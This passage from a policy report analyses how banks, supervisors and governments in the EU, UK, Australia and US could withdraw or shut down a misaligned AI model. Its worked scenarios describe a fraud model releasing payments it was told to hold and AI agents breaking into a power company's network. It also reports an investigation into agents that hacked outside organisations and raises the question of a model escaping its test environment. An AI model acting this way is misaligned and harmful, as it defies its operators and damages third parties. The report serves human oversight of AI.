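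Leaving takes more preparation if the model acts as an agent, meaning that it carries out tasks itself. The Dublin bank might let its model freeze accounts. To withdraw the model, staff must find and cancel every permission it holds and deal with its half-finished tasks. Giving the same permissions to a replacement would be risky, because the bank granted them after watching how the old model behaved. Another speaker at the Eurofi seminar said that organisations will need inventories of their agents and tools to detect suspicious behaviour. An up-to-date inventory would also save hours in an emergency.

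The loss of human skills is harder to repair. Suppose 10,000 suspicious payments reach the model each day, it clears 9,500, and people review the other 500. At five minutes a payment and seven and a half hours a day, this takes about six reviewers. The bank would need about 11 if a replacement model cleared only 9,000, and about 111 if it had to work without a model. It could not train about 100 more reviewers overnight, and the existing six may never have judged the easy cases that the model used to clear.

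The ECB's guide recommends checking regularly that staff have the skills an exit plan calls for. The advice is about moving to another supplier or back in-house, but the Dublin bank could use the same check to find out how many people could still review payments without AI.

Firms may change AI models much more often than they change clouds. The CMA's figure of less than 1% for cloud switching would not include a bank that moves from one developer's model to another's on the same cloud. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering effort of switching clouds, at least somewhat, and they could also help a bank rewrite and test its prompts when it changes models. But the bank would need to be sure that its coding agent did not run on the model it was trying to remove.

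### When the rival has the same fault

An exit plan that names a rival model assumes the rival will be safe when the bank needs it. That assumption is usually reasonable in an outage, since a fire in one company's data centre doesn't damage another's, but it is less reasonable when the problem is misalignment. Two products with different names may run on the same underlying model, and one developer may have built its model on another's open weights. Separate developers may also use similar training methods and data, and so produce models with similar flaws.

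A backup model offers much less protection if it shares flaws with the main one. Suppose two models each have a 5% chance of needing emergency withdrawal in a given year. If their faults are independent, the chance that both will need it is 5% of 5%, or 1 in 400. If half of each model's risk comes from a shared flaw, the chance rises to about 1 in 39, roughly ten times as high. A bank that had to withdraw its main model would then find its backup unsafe about half the time.

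A shared fault is also hard to recognise quickly. When the first model fails, the bank may not know whether the cause lies in that version or in a training method that the whole industry uses. Until somebody finds out, moving to the rival could expose the bank to a danger it does not yet know about.

Even a reliable alternative provider may not have enough capacity for every customer that needs it. If ten banks name the same backup supplier and it has spare capacity for three, each plan looks adequate by itself, but seven will fail if all ten banks switch at once. A Danish official similarly said at the Eurofi seminar that DORA strengthens individual institutions but does not by itself guarantee that critical financial services will continue across the sector. Denmark has therefore examined its whole financial infrastructure for single points of failure. A supervisor could do something similar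 for AI by comparing the fallback models that banks name in their exit plans.

The safest backup for a fraud model is one that does not use a language model. The Dublin bank could keep its older rule-based software running and retain 11 reviewers instead of six. If it had to withdraw every model at once, the reviewers could check the 1,000 riskiest payments each day while the software released or delayed the rest. The bank would catch less fraud and annoy some customers, and it would have to pay for five reviewers it does not normally need.

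## Powers to suspend or end the use of a provider

The Dublin bank's old software and spare reviewers help only if somebody decides to stop using the AI model. If the bank, the developer and the cloud provider all fail to act, an authority may have to. EU financial supervisors can order banks to stop using a designated provider, but only after a procedure that can take months. British regulators can order a designated provider to stop supplying a service the same day. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to take its model off the market, whether or not the developer is designated as critical.

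### Article 42 of DORA

Under the European Union's DORA, the procedure starts with recommendations because a Lead Overseer cannot order a designated provider (CTPP) to change its services. The recommendations can cover matters such as security updates, contract terms and subcontractors. The Lead Overseer must adopt them within three months of finishing any investigation or inspection. Before doing so, it must consult the Oversight Forum, a committee of EU and national supervisors, and give the provider 30 days to explain how the recommendations would affect customers outside finance, such as a hospital that uses the same cloud.

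Under DORA, a Lead Overseer could probably recommend that a cloud provider drop an AI model it already hosts. DORA's examples of recommendations do not include this, but the list is only illustrative. The closest example is a recommendation not to enter into a further subcontracting arrangement with a company outside the EU, if the work supports critical or important functions and the subcontracting poses a "clear and serious risk" to financial stability or to financial firms. That could stop a cloud provider from adding a Californian developer's model, but it does not cover a model the provider already hosts.

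Under Article 42, the provider has 60 calendar days after receiving the recommendations to say that it will follow them or explain why it won't. It can refuse without paying a penalty, because the Lead Overseer can impose daily penalties only for withholding information, obstructing an investigation or failing to report on remedies. If the provider gives no answer or an inadequate one, the Lead Overseer must publicly name it and describe the problem, unless publication would cause disproportionate damage or could seriously jeopardise financial markets.

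Bank supervisors (the ECB for the largest banks, national authorities for most others) then tell the banks about the risks identified in the recommendations, and the banks must take those risks into account. If a supervisor thinks a bank has not done enough, it notifies the bank that it may take a decision "within 60 calendar days". As a last resort, the supervisor can then require the bank to suspend its use of the service until the provider has dealt with the risks. Where necessary, it can require the bank to terminate the contract.

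This order binds the bank, not the provider, whose only duty at this stage is to cooperate with the banks that have to leave. The provider can keep selling the same service to hospitals and to banks whose supervisors have not acted. An Irish bank and a French one could therefore receive different orders about the same model. If a provider's refusal could affect a large number of financial firms, the Lead Overseer may send supervisors a non-binding, non-public opinion to encourage a common approach.

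A suspension can be partial. A supervisor could probably order the Dublin bank to stop using the fraud model but let it keep its customer database on the same cloud, which would make the order much easier to carry out.

Before deciding, the supervisor must consider how serious the provider's non-compliance is, how long it has lasted, whether it was intentional and whether it facilitated a financial crime. It must also consider whether a suspension would put the bank's own operations at risk despite the bank's efforts to avoid disruption. Continuity is only one factor, so a supervisor could order a suspension it expected to be disruptive. But it must give banks the "necessary period of time" to adjust their contracts and carry out their exit strategies. A badly prepared bank needs more time, so it could keep using a dangerous model for longer than a bank with a good fallback.

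### How long the procedure takes

If the provider uses its full 30 days and then its full 60, and the bank's 60 days follow, the procedure takes 150 days. That excludes any investigation beforehand and the time banks need to leave the provider afterwards.

The wording does not clearly make 150 days the minimum. A provider could send its refusal on the first day. Supervisors receive the recommendations at the same time as the provider, and Article 42 does not expressly require them to wait for the provider's answer before they warn the banks. It is also unclear whether the bank's 60 days are a grace period to fix the problem or a window in which the supervisor may decide at any time.

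Other parts of the article favour the slower interpretation. The supervisor has to weigh the risk that the provider has left unaddressed, which is hard to judge before the provider has had time to address it. Supervisors are also expected, under Article 42, to receive reports on what the provider has done about the recommendations before they decide. The article does not limit the length of a suspension or specify the length of the exit period, and it has no emergency procedure. Article 39 mentions that supervisors may also order financial customers to leave a provider that blocks an inspection, but it does not set out a faster procedure for this.

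### Faster powers over banks

DORA's general enforcement powers have no 60-day periods. Article 50 requires EU countries to let their supervisors order a firm to cease conduct that breaches the regulation, and to require the "temporary or permanent cessation" of any practice they consider contrary to it. Suppose the Dublin bank learned that its model was releasing payments it had been instructed to hold, and kept using the model. The supervisor could argue that the bank was failing to manage its technology risk as DORA requires, and order it to stop using the model that day. The supervisor would have to give reasons, and the bank could appeal. National law settles the details, and in some countries the supervisor may have to apply to a court.

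The EU's Capital Requirements Directive offers another route by letting supervisors require a bank to reduce the risk in its activities, products and systems, including outsourced ones.

Neither power depends on designation, which matters because no dedicated AI developer is on the EU list. Article 42 applies to a developer's model only when it is part of a listed company's service. A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication, contrasted the 19 listed companies with unlisted providers that had disruptive incidents. If a bank buys a model directly from its developer, a supervisor would have to use Article 50 of DORA.

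It is less clear whether supervisors can use Article 50 this way against a service from a designated provider. A bank or provider could argue that Article 42 is a special procedure for that case, and that its warnings and waiting periods would be pointless if supervisors could skip them. A supervisor could reply that Article 42 covers a provider's failure to follow recommendations, while Article 50 covers the bank's own breach.

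The preamble is a further reason for the supervisor to be cautious. Under Recital 93, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 42 Follow-up by competent authorities* (2022), national authorities should rely on the Lead Overseer's assessment of a designated provider and agree any measures with the Lead Overseer in advance. Recitals guide interpretation and do not create duties by themselves, but a careful supervisor would probably contact the Lead Overseer before acting.

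If the bank's argument succeeded, designation would slow an emergency withdrawal. A supervisor could immediately stop banks from using an undesignated developer's model, but would need months once the developer was designated. The supervisor's argument seems stronger, since a bank that knowingly runs a dangerous system is in breach whoever supplies it. Still, doubt over which argument is right could delay the withdrawal.

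### British directions and bans

In Britain, section 312N of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets each of the three regulators direct a critical third party (CTP) to do, or refrain from doing, anything if this appears "necessary or expedient" for advancing the regulator's objectives. The provider need not have broken a rule, and the regulator does not have to be satisfied that the direction will leave financial stability unharmed, as it must before imposing a ban. A regulator could therefore direct a cloud provider to stop supplying one AI model to British banks.

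Under section 312O, a direction normally takes effect only when the provider can no longer challenge it. A regulator can make it take effect immediately, or on a set date, if it reasonably considers this necessary. The regulator must put the direction in writing, give its reasons (including for the timing), invite the provider to respond and explain the provider's right to go to the Tribunal, which hears challenges to regulators' decisions. If a direction is immediate, the provider must comply first and object afterwards. The regulator can then keep, change or revoke the direction.

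The regulator must also consult the other two regulators before it acts. The Act makes no exception for emergencies, but it sets no minimum consultation period, so a conference call might be enough. The Bank of England's *Critical third parties approach 2024* (2024) describes the Authorities' Response Framework, through which the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury coordinate their response to major incidents.

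In the same document, the regulators write that they may use formal powers early and "not merely as a last resort", which is almost the reverse of DORA's wording. They will consider how much risk the provider poses to the financial system and how confident they are that it will respond appropriately without an order. A cooperative cloud provider might therefore get a request before a direction. It might prefer the direction, because the immunity from damages covers only what it does under a direction. But the immunity would probably not cover a direction about a model that was harming a few hundred customers of one small bank, because that harm would not threaten the financial system. The provider might then have to defend itself against claims for the disruption.

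A direction binds only the designated company, so it cannot bind an undesignated developer that sells directly to banks. Wraight reports that the Treasury has said oversight of a designated company applies only to specific systemic services. Section 312N is not worded so narrowly, but a designated cloud provider might still object to a direction about a model that is not part of those services.

If a provider does not comply, the regulator can impose the bans in section 312R (*Disciplinary measures*). The FCA's *Critical Third Parties (Statement of Policy Relating to Disciplinary Measures) Instrument 2024* (2024) lists ignoring a direction among the grounds for enforcement. A regulator can attach conditions to a service instead of banning it, for example by requiring a person to approve every payment before the model releases it. The regulator must issue a warning notice and then a decision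 notice, and both the provider and the affected firms can go to the Tribunal. A ban is therefore slower than a direction, and it still has to meet the stability condition.

Another part of the Act lets the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority impose requirements on individual firms, including banks, with immediate effect if necessary. These requirements can cover a firm's use of any supplier, but a regulator would have to impose them on each bank separately.

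### Withdrawal and recall under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act classifies as having "systemic risk", have extra duties. That classification depends on the model, not on whether banks or anyone else would struggle to replace it.

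Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission, where "necessary and appropriate", to request that a developer restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw the model or recall it. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, meaning products built on models. Withdrawing a system prevents further supply, while recalling it means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it for those who already have it. Withdrawing a fraud detection model might stop new banks from signing up, and recalling it would switch it off for existing customers.

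The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with a request. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph describes removal as the measure for the most extreme cases, and WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) associates it with serious ones. Article 93 itself does not require a case to be extreme or limit removal to models with systemic risk.

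Before requesting the withdrawal of a model, the Commission would normally take several steps. It can demand documents and evaluate the model itself or through independent experts. It may also open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Article 93 does not require this dialogue or set a waiting period before a withdrawal request.

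The evaluation powers could help establish whether a model is misaligned. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the European Commission seek access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, including every level of access the developer's employees have. The developer may also have to turn off any logging of what the evaluators do.

The same regulation contains the AI Act's closest equivalent to an immediate direction. Before it opens proceedings for a fine, the Commission can order urgent interim measures, including preventing a model from being made available on the market. It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence indicates at first sight that the Act has been breached (a *prima facie* infringement).

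That second condition could be an obstacle, because a model's failure to follow a bank's instructions does not by itself show that its developer broke the law. The Commission would need evidence of a breach, such as a failure to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer might also challenge the power itself, because the Commission adopted the regulation under provisions of the AI Act on evaluations and the procedure for fines, and Article 93 does not mention interim measures. A court would have to decide whether procedural rules can create a power to stop a model.

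A withdrawal under the AI Act would be much broader than one under DORA, because it would apply to hospitals and newspapers as well as banks. Article 93 also has no equivalent of DORA's exit period. The Commission would have to consider the disruption when deciding whether a measure was appropriate, but the article does not guarantee a bank time to find a replacement. A bank could therefore lose its model under the AI Act before the periods its own supervisor was applying under Article 42 of DORA had ended.

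### One model and 200 banks

Suppose that 200 banks, 120 in the EU and 80 in the UK, use the same model to screen payments. A cloud provider designated in both places supplies it to 90 of the EU banks and 60 of the UK banks. The other 50 buy directly from the developer, which neither the EU nor the UK has designated. One morning, a reviewer in London notices that the model has been releasing payments it was told to hold. By the afternoon, other banks have found the same problem. The developer could stop this by switching the model off, but it wants more time to investigate, and the cloud provider is waiting for the developer to act.

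| Power | By Monday evening | After a week | After four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA Article 42 | No binding order | The provider's 30 days to comment begin | Supervisors have warned the banks and may be able to order a suspension |
| DORA Article 50 | An order to any bank that breaches DORA by continuing | Orders to more banks | Orders continue, subject to appeal |
| UK section 312N | An immediate direction to the cloud provider | The provider can object while the direction applies | The direction lasts until it expires or the regulator revokes it |
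| UK section 312R | No ban | A warning notice, if the provider ignored the direction | A ban, if the provider broke a requirement and stability is not at risk |
| EU AI Act | An interim measure or withdrawal request, if the evidence is sufficient | The same, with better evidence | The same, after a full evaluation |

By Monday evening, the British regulators could direct the cloud provider to stop supplying the model to all 60 of its British bank customers. They would have to decide whether a sudden stop would do more harm than the fault, since some of the 60 might have no other way to screen payments overnight. Because a direction can specify how and by when the provider must act, the regulators could cut off most of the banks that night and give those without an alternative until Wednesday. They would have to impose requirements on the other 20 British banks individually.

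The reviewer's discovery could reach the EU quickly because, according to the FCA, the British regulators have signed a memorandum of understanding to share information about overseeing critical third parties, some of which DORA also covers. EU supervisors could use Article 50 that evening against any of the 120 banks that insisted on keeping the model, including the 30 that buy it directly. But they would need a reasoned order for each bank, and a bank that had learned of the fault only an hour earlier could argue that it had not yet breached anything. The Commission could also legally act that evening, but it would need to gather evidence against the developer within hours, which seems unlikely unless it already had concerns about the model.

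A week later, the British direction would still apply while the cloud provider made its objections. Supervisors in the EU would have a stronger case under Article 50, because any bank still using the model would have had days to react. The Commission could have the developer's internal test results by then and might have enough evidence for an interim measure. Under Article 42, the provider's 30 days to comment would now begin if the Lead Overseer had worked very fast and had draft recommendations ready.

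Counting Monday as day 0, those 30 days would end on day 37, and the provider's 60 days to answer would end on day 97. If supervisors warned the banks on day 97, the banks' 60 days would run until day 157. After four months, on about day 120, the banks would still have more than a month left. A supervisor that treated the banks' 60 days as a window in which it could act could order a suspension at any point after day 97. If it had also warned the banks as soon as the recommendations came out, it might be able to act soon after day 37. Even the reading of Article 42 that lets supervisors act soonest is therefore too slow for an emergency, unless the provider gives up its time to comment. The order could cover only the 90 banks that get the model through the cloud provider.

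After four months, most banks would have moved to another model or hired reviewers, so a ban would be less likely to threaten financial stability. If the cloud provider had ignored the direction, the British regulators could then punish it with a ban that would have been too risky in the first week.

In this example, designation makes a large difference in the UK, because section 312N applies only to designated companies and is the only power that could stop 60 banks from using the model with a single order that evening. Designation adds nothing comparable in the EU, where the fast powers exist without it.

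### Use so far

By early December 2026, no authority had publicly announced using any of these powers to stop an AI model. The EU's financial regime, DORA, had produced its first list of providers only a year earlier, and the first British designations were less than five months old. British regulators must publish a ban, so they could not have imposed one secretly. Authorities could have issued directions or suspension orders without an announcement, because a direction requires only a written notice to the company and DORA does not require supervisors to publish an order to suspend a service.

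The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI (GPAI) models have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026), the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and reserves formal powers for cases where these are not sufficient. It took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent developers requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* puts the number of companies at more than 30.

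Staffing may limit how fast the AI Office can go further. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. Christoph cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain to expand the staff supervising these models to at least 160 by 2030. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Mätzler adds that the office has opened a reporting channel for companies that build products on others' models, which could alert it early to a fault like the one in the example.

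The first serious test concerns models that caused harm before their release to customers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The case raises the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from its testing environment. A power to take models off the market may be of little use against one that its developer has not yet released.

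## Emergency directions to infrastructure operators

An unreleased AI model still runs in a data centre, and the data centre's operator can cut the power. Some laws outside finance let governments give orders to such operators. EU countries can do so under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, and Australia can under its Security of Critical Infrastructure Act. A British bill with similar powers has almost passed through Parliament. A government could use these powers to stop an AI model, and could use most of them to keep one running.

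### The British bill

In September 2024 the British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, the first addition to its list since 2015. The change was administrative and did not let ministers order an operator to switch anything on or off. A team of officials now monitors threats to the sector, and operators get priority help from the National Cyber Security Centre.

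The Commons first passed the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords were due to take up the bill again on 7 December. The bill was therefore not yet law on 5 December, and the two Houses were still settling the final wording.

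For now, ministers would have to rely on older legislation. The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 cover cloud providers but let regulators issue enforcement notices only when a provider has failed in its duties. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations of almost any kind if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or security. Ministers did not use this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

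Clause 43 of the bill would let the Secretary of State give directions to regulated companies, including cloud providers and many data centres, when there is a risk to national security. Foot Anstey's *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill* puts the threshold for data centres at 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if the owner uses the data centre only for its own business. An AI developer's private data centre could therefore be covered, even if it ran only unreleased models.

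The opposition MP Ben Spencer told the committee that a direction could require a company to remove or modify goods and services (*Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate*, Parallel Parliament, 2026). He said the Secretary of State could skip consultation and withhold reasons on national security grounds, so a direction could come within hours. Under clause 44, he said, it would override any conflicting statutory duty.

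In August the government proposed a further power, set out in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026). A "vendor-related direction" would let the Secretary of State order an organisation to stop using a supplier whose products or services could endanger national security. The power would cover only organisations that carry out an activity essential to the economy or daily life, or that supply something such an activity depends on. The supplier could be anywhere in the world and would not need to be regulated, so the Secretary of State could order a power company to stop using a Californian developer's model.

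The direction would have to be necessary and proportionate. The Secretary of State would normally consult both the customer and the supplier, give reasons and publish a notice, but could omit any of these steps on national security grounds. Customers would have a "reasonable period" to do anything the direction required, such as removing software. The text does not guarantee this period for a simple ban on use, so a ban could apply immediately.

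Ministers could give these directions only to organisations listed in regulations, which both Houses of Parliament would normally have to approve first. In an urgent case, ministers could make the regulations immediately, but they would lapse unless Parliament approved them within 28 days. Ministers could therefore add organisations to the list during an emergency, which is much harder under the financial regimes. The government could also require listed organisations to refer certain planned purchases to it, which would let it examine an AI contract before anyone depended on the model.

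The government tabled another amendment on 19 October to help it understand AI security incidents and prevent them recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation would follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says the clause would let the government inspect AI companies and require them to test their models. Smith argues that a developer could count as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or data centre used its model. A clause 43 direction could then probably go to the developer itself.

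Smith objects that Parliament has had little chance to scrutinise the clause, and that Britain depends on foreign models whose developers may delay their release in response to regulation. Smith cites research that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US. If that share grew, a hospital that had to drop one model would have fewer replacements.

### The rejected "kill switch"

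The bill's direction powers cover computer systems in general. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) contains a power specifically for AI. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed that regulations could let the Secretary of State shut down a data centre, or an AI system it runs, as a last resort. Using the power would require reasonable grounds to believe that the AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of important networks and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life.

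Sobel's text would require data-centre operators to prepare for an order by installing the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown, keeping a secure channel open to the government and holding regular emergency exercises. The Secretary of State would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order. If officials switched off systems themselves, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

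The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the Lords, calling it a "vital safety net" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the idea in September. The Cabinet Office argued that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

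That objection is good if the danger is an attack from abroad. It is much weaker if a misaligned model is running inside a British hospital or power company, because the harm would come from British use, and stopping that use would prevent it. The government's directions about vendors are based on the same reasoning.

### The EU's NIS2 directive

The EU's NIS2 directive covers 18 sectors, including cloud providers and companies that sell data-centre services. EU countries had until October 2024 to write it into national law, but 19 had not fully done so by May 2025. The directive applies to most medium-sized and large companies in these sectors without a decision to designate them. The data-centre rules do not cover a site that a company runs only for itself, so a developer testing an unreleased model on its own premises might not be covered. A developer that sells access to a model over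 the internet might count as a cloud provider, though the definition was not written with AI models in mind.

National cybersecurity authorities enforce the directive. Under Article 32, they can give large cloud and data-centre companies binding instructions, including measures needed to "prevent or remedy an incident". An incident is an event that compromises data or networked services, for example by making them unavailable or tampering with them. An AI agent that broke into a customer database would cause an incident, but a model that gave doctors bad advice while working normally in technical terms probably would not.

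The authority must always give detailed reasons for its decision, and the company can challenge the decision. The authority must usually also share its preliminary findings and give the company reasonable time to respond, but it can skip this step when waiting would impede an immediate response to an incident. An instruction to isolate one AI system could therefore be quick, at least if the authority already knew which company to address. Cloud and data-centre companies generally answer to the country where they have their main EU establishment, so a Finnish authority might need help from Ireland to deal with a building in Helsinki if the company's main establishment is in Ireland.

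The directive's suspension power is slower and narrower. If earlier enforcement measures do not work, the authority sets the company a deadline. If the company misses it, the authority can temporarily suspend a certification or authorisation for some or all of its services, or ask the responsible body or a court to do so. The suspension ends when the company fixes the problem. The power puts pressure on a company that refuses to improve its security, but it may have little effect on a data centre that needs no such authorisation to operate.

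### Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act

The Australian Act, passed in 2018 and extended several times since, covers 11 sectors, including data storage and processing. Broadly, a commercial data centre counts as critical if it serves government bodies, or if its operator knows that it handles business-critical data for the owner of another critical asset. A data centre that stores a hospital's records could therefore fall under the Act.

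Section 32 lets the Home Affairs minister direct an operator to do or not do a specified thing if there is a risk of an act or omission that would be "prejudicial to security". The minister must first receive an adverse assessment of the operator from the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), try to negotiate in good faith, and conclude that no existing regulatory system could deal with the risk. The operator normally has 28 days to comment, though the minister can shorten this in urgent cases. The procedure works better when the owner is suspect than when a reputable data centre has a dangerous tenant, because ASIO would have to assess the data-centre company itself.

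Part 3A of the Act is better suited to an emergency. It applies when an incident affects a critical asset and there is a material risk of serious prejudice to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security. The minister can then authorise the head of the Home Affairs department to give an "action direction" if the company is unwilling or unable to resolve the incident. The direction must be reasonably necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. It can also be given to a company in a covered sector whose own assets are unharmed, such as the operator of a data centre from which an AI agent is attacking a power grid.

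If a direction would not be practical and effective, the government can intervene in the operator's systems itself. The minister can authorise the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, to alter data, change how a computer works or disconnect it from a network. The Prime Minister and the Defence Minister must both agree. The power covers only cyber security incidents, which must involve some kind of unauthorised access, modification or impairment. An incident in which a model abused permissions its customer had given it might not qualify.

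The minister must consult the company before giving an authorisation unless the delay would defeat its purpose, and can give the authorisation orally in urgent cases. Each authorisation lasts at most 20 days. A company that follows an action direction in good faith is protected from claims for damages, and anyone who ignores one can go to prison for up to two years.

### Orders so far

By early December 2026, no government had publicly announced using any of these powers to shut down an AI service. The closest British precedent is from 2022, when the government used a separate law to order 35 telecommunications operators to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. That order shows that ministers will ban a supplier that operators depend on, but they gave the operators five years to comply.

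### One building, two customers

Suppose an AI developer rents a hall in a 20-megawatt data centre and fills it with its own servers. Three hospitals keep their patient records in a smaller hall down the corridor. On Friday afternoon, a power company discovers that agents running on the developer's model have broken into its network. The developer wants to take the weekend to investigate.

Suppose an AI developer keeps its machines in one hall of a data centre that also hosts hospital records. The data centre's operator supplies electricity, cooling and network connections but has no access to the developer's machines. It can still switch off the developer's hall in a few minutes without affecting the hospital records, so it could easily follow an order to stop supplying that hall. Closing the whole data centre would take the records offline too.

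Stopping only the model would be harder if a cloud provider rented the whole building and ran the model and the records on shared machines. The building's operator could then turn off everything or nothing, and only the cloud provider could stop the model without also shutting off the records. An authority that sent its order to the building's operator might lose hours before learning this. The authority would also need to ask whether the cloud provider's software would automatically move the model's work to another building.

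The table compares what each power could do in the version with separate halls. The last column assumes the operator has panicked and wants to close the whole site.

| Power | Stop the model | Keep the hospital records available |
|---|---|---|
| UK bill, clause 43 | Probably, since a break-in at a power company could threaten national security | Only if losing the records would threaten national security |
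| UK bill, vendor-related direction | Not through the building's operator, because the developer is its tenant and not its supplier, but the government could tell listed customers to stop using the model | Probably not, because the risk must come from using a supplier |
| NIS2 binding instruction | Probably, as a way to remedy an incident | Yes, because an outage would be an incident |
| Australian action direction | Yes, if the risk is serious enough and the company will not or cannot act | Yes, on the same conditions |

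The laws' stated purpose favours continuity, although their legal tests do not always do so. In the parliamentary debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, the government described the existing rules as a way to keep the lights on, the taps running and the NHS protected. NIS2 requires companies to plan for business continuity. Officials who work under these laws will have spent most of their time preventing outages, so they may find it easier to order a company to restore a service than to shut down a working one.

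The two aims conflict directly if the hospitals also use the model to decide which scans a doctor should read first. Suppose they have 3,000 scans waiting and nobody available to sort them before Monday. A minister could order the operator to keep the developer's hall running over the weekend. If the developer were itself regulated as a critical supplier, the minister might also order it to keep running a model it had decided to withdraw for safety reasons. The developer could argue that the order was disproportionate, but it might have to comply in the meantime.

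A more precise order could reduce the conflict. The minister could require the developer to shut down every agent immediately and keep only the scan-sorting service running, with no connection to outside networks, until Monday morning. That would work only if the developer could separate the two uses on a Friday evening and the hospitals still had reason to trust the model's sorting.

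## United States: the sixteen sectors and the dispute over adding AI

An American official facing the same Friday-evening emergency would have no general power to stop the model. The United States designates whole sectors as critical infrastructure, and designation mainly gives companies information, assistance and a federal agency to work with. Other laws, such as those on banks, pipelines and medical devices, contain powers that could stop an AI model, but most of those powers apply to the model's customers.

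### The sixteen sectors

The 2001 definition of critical infrastructure depends on how much harm its loss would cause and names no industries, so presidents have listed the sectors by directive. The sixteen current sectors are chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industry, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government services and facilities, healthcare, information technology, nuclear power and materials, transport, and water.

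President Biden kept this list unchanged in April 2024 in National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22). Each sector has at least one Sector Risk Management Agency, which deals with the industry day to day, assesses its risks and offers expertise, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Treasury has this role for finance and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for water. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates the whole system and leads eight sectors.

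NSM-22 was apparently still in force in 2026, although the Trump administration had changed much of the system around it. In March 2025 the President ordered a review of critical infrastructure policies, according to Friedman's *Trump issues executive order on risk management with national resilience strategy* (2025). Barracuda's *Responsibility for critical infrastructure security shifts* (2025) gives a 180-day deadline, which passed in September 2025. In June 2026, the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) still treated NSM-22 as the governing framework.

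According to *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026), the administration also abolished the framework under which agencies and companies had worked together, which angered experts and infrastructure operators. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, followed in July 2026. Johnson reports that it lets CISA quickly convene meetings about new threats and CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. CISA could therefore bring OpenAI or Anthropic into the information technology sector without waiting for the President to create an AI sector.

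NSM-22 also required CISA to keep a list of "systemically important entities", organisations whose disruption could cause cascading harm nationwide. CISA had begun mapping them under a former director, Jen Easterly, according to PubKGroup's *CISA Identifying Critical Infrastructure in Advance of Legislation to Regulate It*. The list is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes any AI developer. A comparable list created under a 2013 executive order expressly excluded commercial information technology products, which would probably have kept out most AI models.

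In November 2026 CISA announced another selection. *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements* (Starks, 2026) reports that the agency had chosen about 100 companies for these talks. A government working group first identified companies whose functions matter most to the economy, public health and national security. CISA then compared them with five to six years of intelligence about what foreign hackers seemed to value, and kept the companies that appeared in both. This method finds attractive targets for hackers but could miss a company whose AI model is dangerous because of a flaw in its training.

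The talks may still help with withdrawal. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said many of them covered how a company would isolate its systems and recover. A power company that has practised running without outside connections has also practised running without an AI model it reaches over the internet.

### Where cloud services, data centres and AI fall

Cloud providers belong mainly to the information technology sector, which CISA leads. Data centres have no sector of their own. The American Security Project, a national security think tank, says that AI data centres fall under several sectors with different lead agencies, and that no single agency would lead the response if someone attacked them. One building might host a bank's payments, a hospital's records and a weapons maker's designs, which would involve the Treasury, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Pentagon.

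AI developers have no sector of their own either, though the information technology sector is broad enough to include them. In GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, Andersen doubts that AI itself is critical infrastructure. He describes it as derived from infrastructure, but says the things that make it work, such as data centres and communications networks, are "probably critical". He also wants CISA to rely less on sector labels and focus on the specific systems whose loss would do the most harm.

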